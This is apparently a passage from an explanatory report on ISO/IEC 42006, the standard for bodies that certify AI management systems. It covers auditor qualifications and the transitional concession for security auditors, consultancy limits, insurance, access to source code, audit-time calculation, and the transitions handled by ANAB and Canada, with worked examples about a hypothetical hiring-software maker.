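The draft of ISO/IEC 42006 was well advanced when Schellman was accredited. On 17 October 2024, about three weeks after Schellman's announcement, ISO recorded that the draft could move to its final stage. Voting on the final draft ran from 19 February to 16 April 2025, according to ISO (2025). An accreditation body could therefore have worked from a draft in 2024, as Canada's did. It is not public whether ANAB did so for Schellman.

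ISO/IEC 42006 supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, and a firm has to meet both. The checklist from NABCB, the Indian accreditation body, prints the additions next to the older clauses. There are many on auditors' competence and none on the procedure for handling complaints. The new standard applies only to certification bodies, so it didn't change what a client must do under ISO/IEC 42001.

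### Who may audit an AI management system?

A firm still writes its own criteria for AI auditors, but each auditor must now have at least:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection
- one year of work related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits
- ten days of auditing management systems, or three such audits through both stages, within the past five years

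The wording leaves unclear whether the AI year can be one of the four, and what counts as work "related to AI systems". A year spent training models would qualify, but a firm could argue that a year spent buying AI software does too. The audit experience can come from other standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality management, but someone more experienced must have supervised the auditor.

Every auditor needs a working knowledge of AI, its terminology and the life cycle of an AI system. Between them, the team's members must know all the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 and how organizations implement them. They must also know the law that applies to AI, methods such as machine learning, and how to assess impacts, risks, data quality and bias. Finally, the team must be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system responsible.

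The required knowledge also depends on the client. The certification body defines technical areas by the type of AI (such as image recognition), by its use (such as healthcare), or by both. A team competent to audit Evisort's contract software would not automatically be competent to audit a maker of driverless cars.

The minimum qualifications also apply to people who review audit reports or handle appeals. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already bars a client's auditors from making the certification decision or handling an appeal against it, so a firm with only one AI specialist will struggle to meet ISO/IEC 42006. The person who makes the final decision can have less specialized knowledge, however, as long as someone else reviews the report.

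### Can an information security auditor lead an AI audit?

Suppose a certification body wants an auditor named Ines to lead its 2026 audit of Pellworth, the hypothetical maker of hiring software. Ines has a degree and eight years' experience in information technology. In the past five years she has taken part in a dozen ISO/IEC 27001 audits from start to finish, the first few under supervision. She has completed the 24 hours of training but has never audited an AI management system.

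Ines's security audits satisfy the requirement for general audit experience. To lead a team, she must also have taken part in every stage of at least three management system audits, which she has. But she must have gained this experience under an auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, and she doesn't meet this requirement because her supervisors audited information security.

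A temporary rule solves this by accepting three ISO/IEC 27001 security audits in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. It lasts for up to two years after the year of publication, most naturally read as the end of 2027. The rule is poorly drafted, and it isn't clear whether the substitution applies to the supervisor's audits or the new leader's. Ines benefits either way, as long as her supervisors had done at least three security audits themselves.

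She still needs the year of work related to AI, since the temporary rule replaces only the audit experience requirement. If she has spent a year testing a bank's fraud-detection model, she can lead the Pellworth audit, but if she has worked only on networks and passwords, she can't take part as an auditor. In 2028 she would also need experience under someone who has done three AI audits.

The concession suggests the standard's drafters expected a shortage of experienced AI auditors. Some shortage was unavoidable, because the first people to lead AI audits could not have trained under anyone who had already done three. ANAB alone had 15 applicants before it accredited anyone, and DNV at one point had only one approved AI auditor worldwide. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) gives the "new certification market" as the reason for such specific competence criteria. These sources don't count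 qualified auditors, and a new standard might include a transition period anyway, but two years or more is a long time to go without the normal rule. People who lead audits under the concession can supervise others once they have done three, so the shortage should ease.

By contrast, the 2024 edition of the equivalent standard for information security, ISO/IEC 27006-1, dropped its fixed amounts of work experience and training for auditors, according to IAF. Fixed amounts are a crude measure of competence, but they are easy to check, which probably matters more in a field where few auditors have a track record.

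How much the concession lowers audit quality depends on what the auditor is examining. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 both rest on a risk assessment, a list of controls and a statement of applicability, so someone like Ines knows how to test whether a company follows its own procedures. Her experience is less useful for the impact assessment, so the rest of the team has to make up for it there. A security auditor asks whether Pellworth keeps applicants' résumés safe, and has had little reason to ask whether the ranking is unfair to people who took time off to raise children.

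### Consultancy, outsourcing and insurance

ISO/IEC 42006 specifies what the existing ban on consultancy covers for AI clients. A firm may not advise them on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. For example, it may not act as a client's external data protection officer. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections" or "assessments".

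The firm may still teach public courses if the material is generic, and it may hold a meeting before the audit to settle the audit's scope and check that the client is ready. Auditors can also point out where a client could improve, but they can't recommend a specific solution.

If these examples had been in force in 2024, Schellman's help with StackAware's risk register would have been harder to defend, because it sounds like company-specific advice. The readiness review would still have been allowed if its only purpose was to determine the audit's scope and the client's readiness.

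A certification body also can't outsource any of its ISO/IEC 42001 certification work to another organization. It can still hire individual outside auditors under contract, which ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not count as outsourcing. The ban keeps responsibility in one organization, but it makes the shortage of AI auditors slightly worse because a firm without enough of them can't hand an audit to a better-staffed competitor.

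The older standard requires certification bodies to have "adequate arrangements" for liability, such as insurance or reserves. ISO/IEC 42006 requires an insurance policy or an alternative mechanism that covers personal injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to the annual revenue of the certification body's clients. A body that certifies Anthropic therefore needs far more cover than one whose clients are all the size of Pellworth. The cover is for failures connected with the certification, not product liability, so it would not cover a claim that Pellworth's tool wrongly rejected an applicant.

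### Source code and other confidential material

ISO/IEC 42006 provides a procedure for disputes like Schellman's with ANAB over access to clients' algorithms. Before the audit, the certification body asks the client whether it will withhold anything confidential or sensitive, such as source code, raw data or records of how its controls work. The certification body decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit may not go ahead until it and the client agree on access and on safeguards for trade secrets.

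This is a sensible compromise. Pellworth doesn't have to hand over its code routinely, and the auditors won't need it for most questions about its management system. But if Pellworth also withheld its bias test results, the auditors could hardly check whether it had applied its own four-fifths criterion. The weakness is that the certification body makes the decision, and if it insists on access and the client refuses, it loses the fee, at least for a while. An accreditation body can look for this when it reviews client files.

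### What the certificate must state

Every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so a buyer who asks Pellworth for the statement can check whether it is the one the auditors saw. The certificate must also state that it does not authorize the labeling of products, processes or services. Pellworth may tell customers that its management system is certified, but it can't put a mark on its software that suggests the software itself was certified. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already prohibited such marks, and the new rule adds a warning on the certificate, where buyers will see it.

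ISO/IEC 42006 also makes it harder to draw the scope of a certificate too narrowly. The certification body must make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It must also check that the client's risk assessment covers connections to anything outside the scope. Pellworth can probably still leave out its interview-scheduling chatbot, but if the chatbot passes applicant information to the ranking tool, Pellworth has to assess the risks of that connection.

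### How long should an audit take?

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets out how to calculate audit time, which limits how far a certification body competing on price can cut the number of auditors and days. The contents list from ISO (2025) marks the annex as normative, so certification bodies have to follow it, and Annex B gives nine pages of guidance and worked examples.

The calculation starts with a base time set by the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, according to NSAI, Ireland's standards body, which also certifies companies. The certification body then adjusts that time by percentages for features of the business, such as regulation, and of the AI, such as complexity, sensitive uses and reliance on outside suppliers. The client's role also matters, and NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) distinguishes AI producers, developers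 or providers, users, and clients with more than one role.

Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives base times and attributes them to ISO/IEC 42006. The guide has no date, so the figures could come from a draft, but its categories match NABCB's. These are some of them, in auditor days (one auditor working for one day):

| People in AI-related work | Producer | Developer, provider or user | Multiple roles |
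|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6 | 11.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

Suppose Pellworth has 22 people working full time on its ranking tool and 10 working on it half time. Sensiba counts part-time work as a fraction of a full-time job, so the total is 22 + 5 = 27 full-time jobs. Pellworth is a producer because it designs and sells the tool, and its base time is 8.5 auditor days, or a little over four days each for two auditors. If the adjustments added 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be 10.2 auditor days.

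Pellworth could save money if it forgot to count its part-time staff, because its headcount would fall to 22 and its base time to 7 days. Scope also affects the base time. If Pellworth had bought its chatbot from another company and included it in the scope, Pellworth would be both a producer and a user, and its base time would rise to 11.5 days. Clients therefore have a financial reason to leave systems out, which gives the certification body another reason to check the scope.

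The certification body may divide the total among its auditors but may not reduce it. It must also add time if it needs to evaluate how the client corrected a nonconformity. The yearly surveillance audits take a third as long as the initial audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. For Pellworth, that would be just under three days.

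Headcount is an imperfect guide to how much auditors need to examine. A company of eight people can build a model that affects millions, but its base audit time would be only 5 days. Adjustments for sensitive uses and complexity should add to that small base.

### ANAB's move to the new standard

ISO/IEC 42006 is a voluntary standard, so nobody can make an unaccredited certification body comply with it. Whether an accredited one has to comply depends on what its accreditation body requires and when. BSI tells buyers of the standard that certification bodies now have to comply with it, which is too broad.

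ANAB's current requirements, as listed by ANSI, include ISO/IEC 42006:2025 alongside ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ANAB's own Accreditation Rule 59. A firm that applies today has to meet ISO/IEC 42006, but it is less clear how the standard applies to firms that ANAB accredited earlier. ANAB's notice 544 is titled "ISO/IEC FDIS 42006:2025 and ISO/IEC 42001 Accreditation". FDIS means final draft international standard, so ANAB probably sent the notice between February and July 2025 to prepare firms for the change. ANAB's index of notices shows only titles, and none of the six later titles mentions a separate transition to ISO/IEC 42006.

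Neither the index nor the list of requirements includes a deadline for existing firms to adopt ISO/IEC 42006. When the equivalent information security standard came out in March 2024, ANSI reported that accredited firms had 24 months from the end of that month to adopt it. The same interval would give firms until 31 July 2027 for ISO/IEC 42006. This date is only a guess at what ANAB decided, particularly because the information security standard replaced an earlier edition, while ISO/IEC 42006 is new.

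Schellman's own transition does not appear in either place. ANAB assesses offices yearly, so its assessors have probably visited Schellman at least once since July 2025 and had the chance to check it against the new requirements. A client can ask Schellman when it made the transition and whether ANAB has assessed it.

### Canada's pilot

The Standards Council of Canada was more open about how it handled the gap. It accredited its first firm, MHM Advisory, using the draft of ISO/IEC 42006, and then began moving the firm to the published version. New applicants must meet the published version from the start. Sartoretto, the Council's communications adviser, describes the process in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*.

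The Council had begun a pilot before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. One part assessed an organization's management system against the draft standard, and the other reviewed individual AI products and services, much as product certification does. Running both let the Council test how a company's management controls connect to evidence about what it sells, which certifying a management system alone does not examine.

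The pilot led the Council to ask for stronger evidence in audits and to clarify what auditors need to know. It also showed that it is important to keep an inventory of AI systems, trace where data came from, control changes, and manage the risks of rented models. Sartoretto does not say how many organizations took part or what their results were, so the evidence for these lessons is hard to judge.

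The most important lesson was that ISO/IEC 42001 alone is too general for higher-risk uses. The Council recommends pairing it with a scheme specific to the sector or application, with criteria that auditors can test and rules for how much to sample. Food safety and forestry certification already work this way. A scheme for hiring software could, for instance, set a minimum ratio between the shares of women and men that a tool shortlists, and specify how many releases auditors should check. Pellworth would no longer choose its own threshold, and two certification bodies would be less likely to reach different conclusions about the same company.

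ISO/IEC 42006 does not provide such criteria, but it allows auditors to work to additional documents and schemes that could. It makes the auditors more competent to judge Pellworth's process, while Pellworth still decides how much bias is too much. Not all accreditation bodies have followed Canada's reasoning. NABCB decided not to divide its AI accreditation by sector, so an Indian firm's accreditation covers both hospitals and video games, and the firm must ensure that each audit team knows the client's field.
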